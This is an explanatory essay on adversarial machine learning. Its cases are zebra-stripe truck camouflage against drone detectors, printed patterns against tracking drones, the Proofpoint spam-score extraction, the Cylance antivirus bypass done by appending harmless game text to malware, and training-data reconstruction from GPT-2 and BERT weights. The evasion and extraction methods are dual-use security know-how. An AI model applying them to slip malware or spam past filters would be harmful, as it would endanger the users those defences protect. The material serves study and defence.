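Russia's motive for the stripes, as for the tyres, is a well-supported inference. Russian military bloggers who posted the photographs wrote that the paint was meant to confuse drone guidance, and James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, thought it "almost certainly" was. But the bloggers do not speak for the army, and one of them doubted that breaking up the silhouette would affect modern algorithms.

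No one has published measurements of how well the stripes work in the field. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the stripes would not hinder his crews at all. He would probably have said this even if the stripes worked, to avoid telling Russia that they did.

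The ships of 1918 show how hard it is to measure whether camouflage works, even with good records. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) cites a British Admiralty analysis in which submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ones on 1.12%. But 43% of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. American figures looked better for the paint, with 78 plain merchant ships and 18 painted ones sunk between March and November 1918, but these totals mean little without the number of each kind at sea.

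A count of burnt-out striped trucks would have the same defect. Researchers would need to know how many striped and plain trucks were on the road, and whether software or a person had found each one that was hit. According to Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, which helps establish the number of hits but not how many trucks of each kind were on the road or how each target was found.

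### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. Ukraine would have to retrain its model on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint and start the cycle again. Brave1's spokesman said the Russians are "continuously testing new camouflage" and Ukraine is adapting too, but he would not discuss specifics.

The result depends on which side is faster. Suppose Russia changes the pattern every *P* days, and Ukraine's retraining time is *R* days, counted from the day a pattern first appears. Each pattern protects the trucks until Ukraine deploys the updated model, or until Russia replaces the pattern if that happens sooner. The share of time for which the trucks have protection is therefore

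$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{P}\right)$$

With *P* = 30 and *R* = 180, the share is 1, or full protection, because Ukraine's update arrives five months after Russia stops using the pattern. With *R* = 7, the share is 7/30, or 23%, and Russia would have to repaint every truck weekly to regain full protection.

The 180 days match the six months in Moore's hypothetical example, and the 7 days only illustrate a fast owner. Ukraine has not published its real retraining time. Little is known about how long a pattern lasts, either. RFE/RL took the swirling design as a possible sign that Russia was already moving on from stripes, but Newdick had reported both designs by 1 June. They may just be the work of two different paint shops.

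The formula assumes that a pattern works perfectly until the update and not at all afterwards. Some experimental evidence supports the second half of this assumption. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study by the American think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues added simulated metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images. The detector's score for locating and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained it on images with reflectors, the score was 56, so the countermeasure lost almost all its effect.

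Perfect protection before the update is much less plausible. If the stripes hid only 40% of the trucks that the model would otherwise have found, the 23% would shrink to an average of about 9%.

The formula also assumes that every truck gets its new paint on the same day. A real fleet takes longer, and Ukraine can start retraining with examples of the first striped trucks. If retraining takes seven days, a truck painted on day 5 is protected for two days and a truck painted on day 10 isn't protected at all. Testing a pattern on a few trucks therefore reduces the protection for trucks painted later, which is one reason to hold a countermeasure back until it can be used on a large scale.

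A third assumption is that learning one pattern does not help with the next. Ukraine could try to prepare for new patterns by adding thousands of random paint schemes to its pictures of trucks. Newdick notes that developers can train such models quickly in a digital environment, but that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an unlimited supply of patterns. If the training taught the model to ignore paint, any new pattern Russia used would be useless from its first day, but the model could no longer use colour to tell army trucks from civilian ones.

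An army may take longer to notice a countermeasure than to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and sending out a software update takes hours. They say the time to detect the problem is highly variable, because nothing alerts the army when a model misses an object. Russian bloggers shortened this stage for Ukraine by posting photographs of the trucks. However, a few dozen roadside pictures are far fewer than the thousands of images Humphreys had in mind, most of which should show the trucks from the air.

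### Patterns computed from a model

An attacker can design zebra stripes without a model, but with access to the target model, or to a stand-in for it, they can compute a pattern that is especially effective against it. Most academic research is about attacks of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues examined whether an enemy could use them to hide something from American surveillance.

They first measured how much the attacker has to know. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and dogs. It classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then computed altered pictures assuming five levels of attacker knowledge about the model's weights, training data and architecture (the type and size of the network).

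| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The weights | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 |
| Architecture only | 58 |
| Training data only | 57 |
| None of these | 55 |

Having the owner's training data made the attack only two points stronger when the attacker had the architecture wrong, and five points stronger when the attacker had it right. These small gains may understate the value of recreating the data for military vehicles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so uniform that an attacker's own set yields nearly the same model. Photographs of Russian trucks from a roadside and from a drone differ much more. The attackers could also alter every pixel of a picture, which isn't possible when disguising a real truck.

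Next, the researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep in the desert, or laid them along its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of the three detectors they were attacking. Adding the patterns to images digitally cut detection almost to zero. The printed versions disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. For surveillance from much further away, the researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field.

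Zhang and colleagues concluded that a moving vehicle could not feasibly carry such a pattern on its roof or in its camouflage paint. Even if the pattern defeated the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still correctly detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average in video at 30 frames per second. This calculation assumes, as they state, that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

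The study also found that simpler methods often take fewer resources and work better. Its clearest figures are for audio. A system that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time. An almost inaudible computed distortion reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison slightly favours the simpler methods, because the computed distortion was designed to disrupt speech transcription.

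Zebra stripes are closer to the static. Designing them requires no knowledge of the model's weights, and the objection about altitude applies less strongly because broad stripes are visible from higher up than a fine pattern. From far enough away, the black and white blur into grey, but the truck still looks different from a green one.

### Umbrellas against tracking drones

Later work has tested computed patterns on drones that anyone can buy. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, studied drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. When tracking starts, the drone stores a picture of the person. A neural network then searches each new frame for that person and draws a box around them. This combines the two methods described earlier, because a trained network compares each frame with a stored picture. If the box shrinks, the drone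 flies closer until the box returns to its original size. The researchers printed umbrellas with patterns that make the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches.

The attackers designed the patterns on four publicly available tracking networks. In the first physical tests, they knew everything about the network. The drone did not fly in these tests. Instead, an experimenter carried it forward for as long as the tracker's box was too small. The two patterns designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres.

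The researchers knew much less about the software in three commercial drones, each of which they tested in ten flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights, and within 6 metres in three, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight, but both follow a person from only about 2 metres, so they had little distance to cover. With only ten flights per drone, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

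Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern roughly resembles a standing person, which the researchers think helps it transfer from one network to another. In tests on video, human-shaped patterns averaged 13% on networks other than the one they were designed for, compared with 4% for the patterns that had done best in the physical tests. The score averages success over stricter and looser requirements for how much the box must shrink. Fitting a pattern closely to one network therefore seems to make it less useful against others. An attacker without access to the model may do better with an easily guessed feature that any model for the task is likely to have learned, such as the shape of a person.

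A photograph of a person printed on the umbrella was a poor substitute for a computed pattern. When the researchers changed both the person and the place, photographs scored 12.6% and computed patterns scored 34.0%. The researchers had full knowledge of the network this time.

*FlyTrap* weakens part of the RAND finding, because it shows that a pattern designed on substitute networks can work outdoors against a finished product, and an umbrella is cheap and easy to carry. The two studies largely agree on distance. Xie and colleagues' patterns worked well up to 20 metres and might reach 30 or 40 with a high-resolution camera, while RAND's stopped working at about 30. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that published academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice.

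None of this makes a computed pattern look practical for a truck when a drone is searching for it from high above. The umbrella has a further drawback for a truck crew because it works by bringing the drone closer.

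## Copying two commercial security filters

In 2019 two pairs of security researchers set out to fool models inside products on sale. This gave them better access than Russian truck crews, who cannot test a paint scheme on the software in a Ukrainian drone. One pair copied the scoring of a spam filter made by the American company Proofpoint. The other took apart an antivirus program from Cylance, which BlackBerry had just bought. Here the companies are the owners and the researchers are the opponents, though the researchers were only showing what a spammer or malware author could do. Both companies replied in public.

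### Scores in the message headers

Every email carries headers, lines of technical information that most readers never see. Proofpoint's filter wrote its spam scores in these headers, mainly to show customers how their mail had scored. If a customer's mail system bounced a message back to its sender, the returned message could include the scores.

In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) described collecting these scores and using them to build a "copy-cat model". MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces them. The headers contained several scores, so the researchers first checked how the scores were correlated and picked the one that best reflected the filter's overall rating of a message. That score mostly ranged from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer mail. This gave them a set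 of emails labelled by Proofpoint's own filter.

They then trained a neural network as a stand-in for the filter, predicting the score from the words in a message and ignoring their order. They searched this model for the words that raised or lowered the score most, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

This was model extraction and did not recover Proofpoint's training set, but it gave the researchers a ranking of the features, which is why they would have wanted the training set. The public descriptions show that the method worked but give no success rate.

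### Proofpoint's reply

NIST added the problem to the US government's database of software vulnerabilities on 30 March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The copied engine, MLX, only detects spam, and the company uses other tools against viruses and malware. The vast majority of customers also run a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint changes its spam rules every five minutes. The researchers copied an interim score, which the product does not use directly to block spam.

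The second engine is a good defense against copying. If it can score the same message differently for two recipients, and differently again an hour later, a stand-in trained on old scores will predict its scores poorly. But Proofpoint did not publish a test of how many of the researchers' emails would have got past both engines, and customers who ran only MLX lacked this protection.

The other points are less convincing. New rules every five minutes do not help much if the model meanwhile scores individual words the same way, and Proofpoint did not say how often it retrained MLX. An opponent can use any score that rises and falls with the verdict, even an interim one that does not itself trigger a block, and the researchers had chosen this one because it moved with the others.

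Proofpoint also acknowledged that all versions of the email product were affected and recommended two changes to address the leak itself. Customers could set the filter to reject mail for non-existent recipients before it reached a system that might bounce it, and they could stop adding the scores to messages.

### A video game in an antivirus program

Cylance's selling point for its antivirus program, CylancePROTECT, was machine learning. Ryan Permeh, the company's founder and chief scientist, said that Cylance trained the model on about a billion files, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a small Sydney firm, had none of those files, but they had the model because the program runs on the customer's own computer.

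This is much like capturing a drone with its computer intact, except that anyone could buy a copy of the program. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the key was on the same machine. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the researchers did not need the key at first, because they could get the program's own code to score any file, in private and as often as they wanted. Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

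Next the researchers studied the model's features, of which there were about 7,000. They supposed Cylance had selected these from a much longer list. Some features, such as how a program's file is divided into sections, were hard to change without breaking the program. Others depended only on what text the file contained, and text is easy to add.

Ashkenazy and Zini found which text to use in a separate part of the product, a short list of exceptions that could overrule the main model. The list covered a few dozen families of programs, and one entry had the name of a popular video game. They guessed that the model had once misclassified the game as malware, that Cylance had added an exception, and that later training had then led the model to treat text from the game as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

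The researchers bought the game and added text from it to a well-known hacking tool, without changing what the tool did. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999. Permeh came close to conceding their account of the training, though the result alone does not prove it. Speaking to Vice about learning what good files look like, he said it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". One clue about how the owner had corrected a mistake was more useful to the researchers than a large sample of the billion files would have been.

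Skylight Cyber then tested the method on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and reported that it worked on all of them. Vice reports that on a wider sample of 384 malicious files, the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, and about 84% of the files passed as harmless. A stronger version of the same change raised that share to 88.54%, or 340 files.

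Few of these files can have passed before the change, when their average score was −0.92. Even if every file the model caught had the lowest possible score, at most about 8% of the files could have scored above zero. The researchers also ran modified files on machines protected by the product, and no other part of the product blocked them.

### Cylance's patch

Skylight published on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first. Zini told SecurityWeek, in *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*, that Skylight saw it as a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that disclosure is less common for bypasses. Skylight did not publish the name of the game or the text it had used, but gave Cylance the details it needed for a fix.

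Three days later BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that this was "not a universal bypass as reported", but a technique that got past one of its anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company said it had already fixed the scoring on its own servers and would update customers' computers within days. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Cylance as saying that it had added checks for tampering, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate.

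Cylance was right that the bypass was not universal, since at least 44 of the 384 files still failed to pass. Its description of the impact is harder to accept. Its internal tests produced a bypass 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US-sponsored group that tracks software flaws. That is well below Skylight's figure, and the two sides may have tested different files, but it is still a high rate for a change that takes little skill. The bypass also worked against the machine learning, which Permeh said took precedence over the product's signatures and hand-written rules.

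The two sides also disagreed about how long a proper repair would take. Permeh, who said Cylance normally retrained its models about every six months, did not expect this repair to take long. Ashkenazy thought Cylance could quickly block the particular text, but would have to choose new features, then retrain and test the model, to remove the bias. He said the bias was there because the model had been raising false alarms about games.

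The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. However, it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this on experience with other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether program files were different.

On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check. Retraining therefore took three days for the company's servers and more than seven weeks for home users. Skylight nevertheless published the name of the game and the text that day, and anyone could then have used the text against the home edition.

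### Why errors carry over from a copy

Ashkenazy and Zini could try every change on the owner's model. Pearce and Landers designed their emails on a copy, so their method depended on the copy and the original making the same mistakes.

A short calculation by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explains how two models can do so even if they look nothing alike inside. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and combines them using weights $w$, so that its score is $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network holds the same information in scrambled form. Its internal numbers are $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is any matrix that has an inverse. If an opponent makes a change $\delta$ to the input, the second network's score is

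$$(Q^{T}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)) = w \cdot \phi(x+\delta)$$

which is exactly the first network's score. The scrambling cancels out, so every change to the input has the same effect on both.

Changes to the internal numbers do not carry over in this way. If $Q$ is a random rotation and there are $H$ internal numbers, the best such attack on the first network has on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the second, or 3.5% when $H = 512$. It is also as likely to push the score the wrong way as the right way. An opponent's stand-in therefore has to respond to inputs as the original does, but it does not need similar weights.

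Real copies only approximate the original. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, with different random starting points. Altered pictures designed on some of these networks worked almost as well on the others. Larger alterations strengthened the attack on the networks they were designed on but did not help it transfer to the others. Designing the alterations on several networks at once did not seem to help either. Training several stand-ins may still be a useful precaution, because these networks were very similar and stand-ins of different types should reveal more.

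A stand-in, like any model, is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, and messages designed to evade a filter are usually unlike that data. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) took a small network that had learned to read handwritten digits, queried it with all 60,000 of its training pictures, and trained copies on the outputs. The copies matched the network almost perfectly on digits, but their error was tens of thousands of times larger on pictures of clothing.

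The network had about 407,000 weights, and 60,000 answers were too few to determine them. The researchers recovered the weights almost exactly after adding digits with a particular kind of noise, which drew a wider range of responses from the network. Ordinary alterations, such as rotating the pictures, did not work. So even an opponent who has the owner's entire training set should query the model with other inputs as well.

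### Which knowledge helps most

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) separated the kinds of knowledge an opponent might lack. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage, which is the share of the features the opponent can change. In one set of experiments, the opponent tried to make a digit classifier give a particular wrong answer. Each experiment consisted of 100 attacks designed on a stand-in for that classifier.

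| Opponent's limitation | Success on the stand-in | Success on the owner's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Cannot see the outer 32% of each picture | 67% | 3% |
| Cannot see the outer 62% | 86% | 7% |
| Stand-in has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Stand-in has narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has only 70% of the training examples | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of each picture | 80% | 4% |
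| Can change 41% | 80% | 34% |
| Can change 62% | 80% | 80% |

Hidden features weakened the attacks more than the other two gaps in knowledge did. The attacks looked successful on the stand-in no matter what the opponent didn't know, so an opponent who could not test them on the real model would not have known that most of them failed. Pearce and Landers avoided this problem by sending their emails to the live filter.

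Missing training examples mattered far more here than in the RAND experiments on tiny images, where an attacker without the owner's data did nearly as well as one who had it. One likely reason is that the RAND team counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas Suciu and colleagues required a specific one out of ten. Suciu and colleagues also suggest that the attacker in earlier work, which had a success rate above 80%, did better because he had expanded a small training set with carefully chosen altered examples, making the stand-in a closer copy. This fits Beiser and colleagues' findings on choosing queries.

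Keeping features secret protects some systems more than others. Suciu and colleagues also studied poisoning, in which the opponent plants misleading examples in the owner's training set. Against a detector of malicious Android apps, poisoning succeeded in 50% of attempts when the opponent had full knowledge, 12% when they knew three fifths of the features, and only 3% when they knew a fifth. Against an image classifier, hiding the edges of the pictures made little difference, perhaps because the rest of each picture was distinctive enough.

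*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) was a much larger experiment on evasion. It tested seven types of Android malware detector with three sets of features, in 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target. The opponent could add harmless code to a malicious app and saw only the target's verdict, not a score. The paper compared two methods. In one, the opponent prepared files that fooled the stand-in and sent them to the target unchanged. In the other, a program learned to modify apps on the stand-in, then kept adjusting each file, with up to 20 tries on the target.

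| Difference between stand-in and target | Prepared files | Up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Examples from another year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Type, features and year | 41.3% | 73.0% |

The opponent did no worse with examples from the wrong year. This suggests that data of the right kind may be good enough for recreating a training set, even if it is out of date. The experiment cannot show what the owner's exact files would have added, because the stand-in never had them.

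Features again mattered most, but for prepared files the gap between features and model type was small enough to be due to chance. A mismatch in features had nearly stopped the attacks in the digit experiments, where the opponent could not see the outer pixels at all. It did not come close to stopping them here, because the three feature sets overlapped and code that the opponent added to change one set often changed another.

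*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that the stand-ins in earlier work usually had the same features as the target, with a smaller training set or a different design. Those experiments therefore did not test whether an attacker could work out the features, which are the most useful thing to know. The opponents in the two commercial cases also knew the features, because anyone would guess that a spam filter looks at words, and Cylance shipped its features to every customer.

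McFadden and colleagues also tested retraining, which is relevant to the CERT Coordination Center's doubts about Cylance's patch. They retrained detectors over 15 rounds on apps that had evaded them using half of the available code fragments. An attacker with full access to the detector then succeeded only 8.7% of the time with the same fragments, but 91.3% of the time with all of them. *Phantomware* (2026), another paper on malware detection, also criticises such retraining for teaching a detector to recognise the particular changes in its examples. If Cylance's detector behaved similarly, removing the features that Skylight had exploited would have done little against an opponent who found a different set.

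### Who needs to see the score

A spam filter's score helps a customer find out why their invoices keep landing in the spam folder. It shows whether a message was far above the spam threshold or only just over it, and whether a change of settings has made a difference, which an opponent also wants to know.

The invented truck detector shows how much more an opponent can learn from a score than from a verdict. Changing only the paint or only the Z lowered the score from 99% to just over 50%. An opponent who sees only verdicts still gets "truck" each time and may conclude that paint is useless. An opponent who sees the scores can tell that either change almost works, and will probably try both together. A score from 1 to 999 can convey nearly 10 bits of information, whereas a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one.

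*Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML* (Pearce, 2021), a set of slides for a security conference, lists email headers, confidence scores and probabilities among the places where an attacker might look for a model's outputs. An owner can hide these outputs from outsiders while still showing them to customers, for instance by removing the headers from any mail that leaves the customer's network. Proofpoint said that removing the headers altogether would not affect how well the filter worked, but it let each customer decide. A customer who kept the headers and allowed bounces would have helped an attacker copy an engine that other customers also relied on.

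Hiding scores slows the opponent and makes the attack more conspicuous, but does not stop it. McFadden and colleagues saw only verdicts, yet even when they added code to the apps at random, 59.4% of the apps got through within 20 tries. Of the files prepared using only the stand-in, 43.3% got through. An owner who hides scores therefore also has to limit the number of tries or detect when someone sends 20 versions of the same app.

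That is possible for a service like Proofpoint's, where every attempt passes through a filter that the company maintains, but it was not possible for Cylance, because researchers could run the model themselves without being monitored. For the same reason, removing the scores that the program wrote to a log would have made little difference.

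## Approximating training data from published weights

Cylance's customers received its model inside a product, but many developers publish their weights. An opponent who downloads the weights, or extracts them from a captured drone with unencrypted modules, can test countermeasures on the model and may also be able to reconstruct its training data.

### A sum of gradients

To decide how to adjust the weights for an example, the training procedure calculates a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the model's output on that example would rise if the weight increased slightly. The procedure then moves the weights along the gradient if the output was too low, or against it if the output was too high. By the end, the total change is roughly a sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by some number:

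$$\Delta\theta \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \nabla f(x_i)$$

$\theta$ is all the weights, and $\Delta\theta$ is the final weights minus the starting weights. $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training examples, $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on it, and $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the gradient of that output. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that example moved the weights overall, and it is negative if training lowered the output. The sum is approximate because the gradients change during training in most models.

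Reconstruction solves this equation for the owner's pictures and the coefficients, which the opponent does not have. The opponent does have $\Delta\theta$ and can calculate the gradient for any picture. The method in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of trial pictures, finds the coefficients that bring the sum closest to $\Delta\theta$, and adjusts the pictures to shrink the remaining gap. This is much like training, except that the pictures change and the weights stay fixed.

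The opponent needs the starting weights to calculate $\Delta\theta$. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced this kind of attack, did not use them. When certain networks train for long enough, the starting weights stop mattering and the final weights are proportional to a sum of gradients. Only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have coefficients above zero in that sum, so the attack can recover only those. These may be the most useful examples for a camouflage designer, because they include the trucks that the model only just recognises.

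### Two trucks or one

Different training sets can produce the same sum. Suppose a model multiplies two features, green paint and a Z, by one weight each and adds the results. The gradient of this linear model is simply the example itself. If training moved the weights from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the training set may have contained a green truck without a Z, written (1, 0), and a truck with a Z but no green paint, written (0, 1):

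$$3 \cdot (1, 0) + 4 \cdot (0, 1) = (3, 4)$$

A single truck with some of each feature produces exactly the same change:

$$5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$$

The opponent cannot tell from the weights whether the owner had two trucks or one. Knowing that the owner scaled every example to the same length does not help, because all three examples have length 1. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the same as one fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2).

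This ambiguity matters to an opponent who wants to find out what the owner has photographed, but not to one who only wants to hide a truck, because both training sets produce the same model with the same weak points.

More complicated models leave less ambiguity about the training data. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed small networks whose internal units each take a weighted sum of the inputs and raise it to a power. With a power of one, the trained weights determine only a weighted sum of the examples, as in the truck case. With a power of two, they determine the weighted sums of the squares and products of the features. These distinguish the two trucks from the single one, because the weighted sums of squares are 3 and 4 for the two trucks but 1.8 and 3.2 for the single truck.

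Squares still leave some training sets indistinguishable. With coefficients of 1, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same sums of squares and products as the pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). But the cubes of the first feature add up to 1 in the first pair and −0.296 in the second. Shen and colleagues prove that with a power of three or more, the weights almost always determine the individual examples near the boundary, if the examples are independent and of equal length and the network has enough units.

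The number of units the proof requires grows quickly with the size of the input. For a power of three and $d$ input values, it is $d(d+1)/2$. The two truck features need 3 units, but a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, needs about 4.7 million. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller networks may not be safe.

Most image networks use a different type of unit, the ReLU, which passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If two pictures switch on the same units, the network is linear in the region containing both, and the ambiguity returns. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that if two such pictures also have the same label, a suitable average can replace them without changing how well the equation fits. One picture can likewise be split into two. In two-layer networks, if the training pictures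 do not vary in every possible direction, infinitely many false training sets fit perfectly, some of them as far from the real one as you like.

Assumptions about the data can rule out many of these false sets. In one experiment, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial examples and ran the attack from starting points at various distances from the true range of the data. All the runs fitted the weights about equally well, but those that started farther away produced worse reconstructions. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures after adding a constant to every pixel value. The attack recovered vague traits of a few pictures when the constant was 0.5 and failed entirely when it was 5.

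Refael and colleagues therefore suggest a secret shift as a defence. This could protect weights published without the rest of the software. It would be less useful on a drone, whose computer has to apply the same shift to every camera frame, so anyone who could read the weights could probably read the shift too. The researchers also concede that an attacker might be able to infer the range of the data from the model.

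### Choosing substitute texts

A pool of candidates narrows the search differently. If the opponent's pool contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0.6, 0.8), only one answer is left. If it contains only (0.6, 0.8), the search returns the wrong truck, but training on it produces the same model.

Morris and colleagues obtained their substitute for a news classifier's training data this way. They studied *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model, the *base model*, further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The opponent has both the base model and the final one, so they can compute the change in weights, $\Delta\theta$. Text cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can, so their method, SELECT, picks existing texts from a public collection.

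The owner's final model first labels every text in the pool. SELECT then calculates how a training step on each text would change the weights, and favours texts that would move the base model towards the final one. Because a text's effect can change during training, the method repeats the calculation at several artificial models whose weights lie on a straight line between the two. It uses only the network's last layer to save computing time. It then selects texts one by one according to their combined effect. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores instead produced a worse news classifier than choosing at random (48% against 66%), probably because those texts were too alike.

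For each of three tasks, the researchers chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages in this way and fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on them. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the owner's real data.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Owner's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
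| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The news result, which the paper's abstract reports, is by far the best. For film reviews, the model retrained on the selected passages scored only 14 points above chance. Even the random passages carried labels from the owner's model, so the first column already includes some of the benefit of copying that model's behaviour. The comparison also slightly favours the opponent, because the researchers used a validation set to choose which version of each retrained model to keep, and an opponent might not have one.

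The results depend heavily on the pool. When the substitute texts for the news classifier came from film reviews instead of Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 79% to 36%. An army trying this with pictures would need a pool that at least resembled the enemy's training images. Holiday photographs would probably be a poor source for a model that detects trucks from the air.

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models on general web text and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the larger model, perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with gradient-based selection, and 2.01 with the real data. On the smaller model, the gradients added almost nothing, since gradient-based selection gave 2.61 and choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63.

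The selected texts were only slightly more similar to the real data than the random ones were. On the news task, the measured distance in meaning from the real data was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for selected texts, compared with 0.685 when the researchers put in real examples. A substitute set can reproduce much of a model's behaviour and still be a poor guide to what the owner's files contain.

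### Estimating the mix

An opponent may care less about single examples than about proportions, such as what share of the owner's pictures show trucks in snow. WARP, the method of Huang and colleagues, estimates the proportions from the same two sets of weights. It constructs artificial points between the base and final models and measures how strongly labelled samples from each category would pull the weights at each point towards the final model. A category that made up more of the training set should pull harder.

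A small neural network then converts these measurements into percentages. To train it, the opponent fine-tunes the base model many times on their own mixes, for which they know the correct percentages. Huang and colleagues had 40 such models for each dataset, and trained the network on 32 at a time and tested it on the other eight. They tested BERT, an older Google language model, and GPT-2 on four collections of text, treating the classes within each collection as the sources to be estimated. The table gives the average error per class in percentage points, using the version of WARP with the lowest overall error for each model. "Membership" is an estimate made by adding up the results of membership tests on individual texts.

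| Collection | Equal shares | Membership, BERT | WARP, BERT | Membership, GPT-2 | WARP, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (3 classes) | 22.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| News (4) | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Yelp reviews (5) | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Yahoo questions (10) | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

WARP had the lower average error on both models, but membership tests did better in four of the eight comparisons. The researchers had set the cut-off for those tests to the value that detected members most accurately, which an opponent could not do without already knowing whether some examples were in the training data. On Yahoo questions with GPT-2, WARP was barely better than assuming equal shares. With an error of 11.5 points, as on news with GPT-2, a class with a true share of 40% might easily be estimated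 at 28% or 52%. That is accurate enough to identify the owner's main source, but not to detect that a small one is missing.

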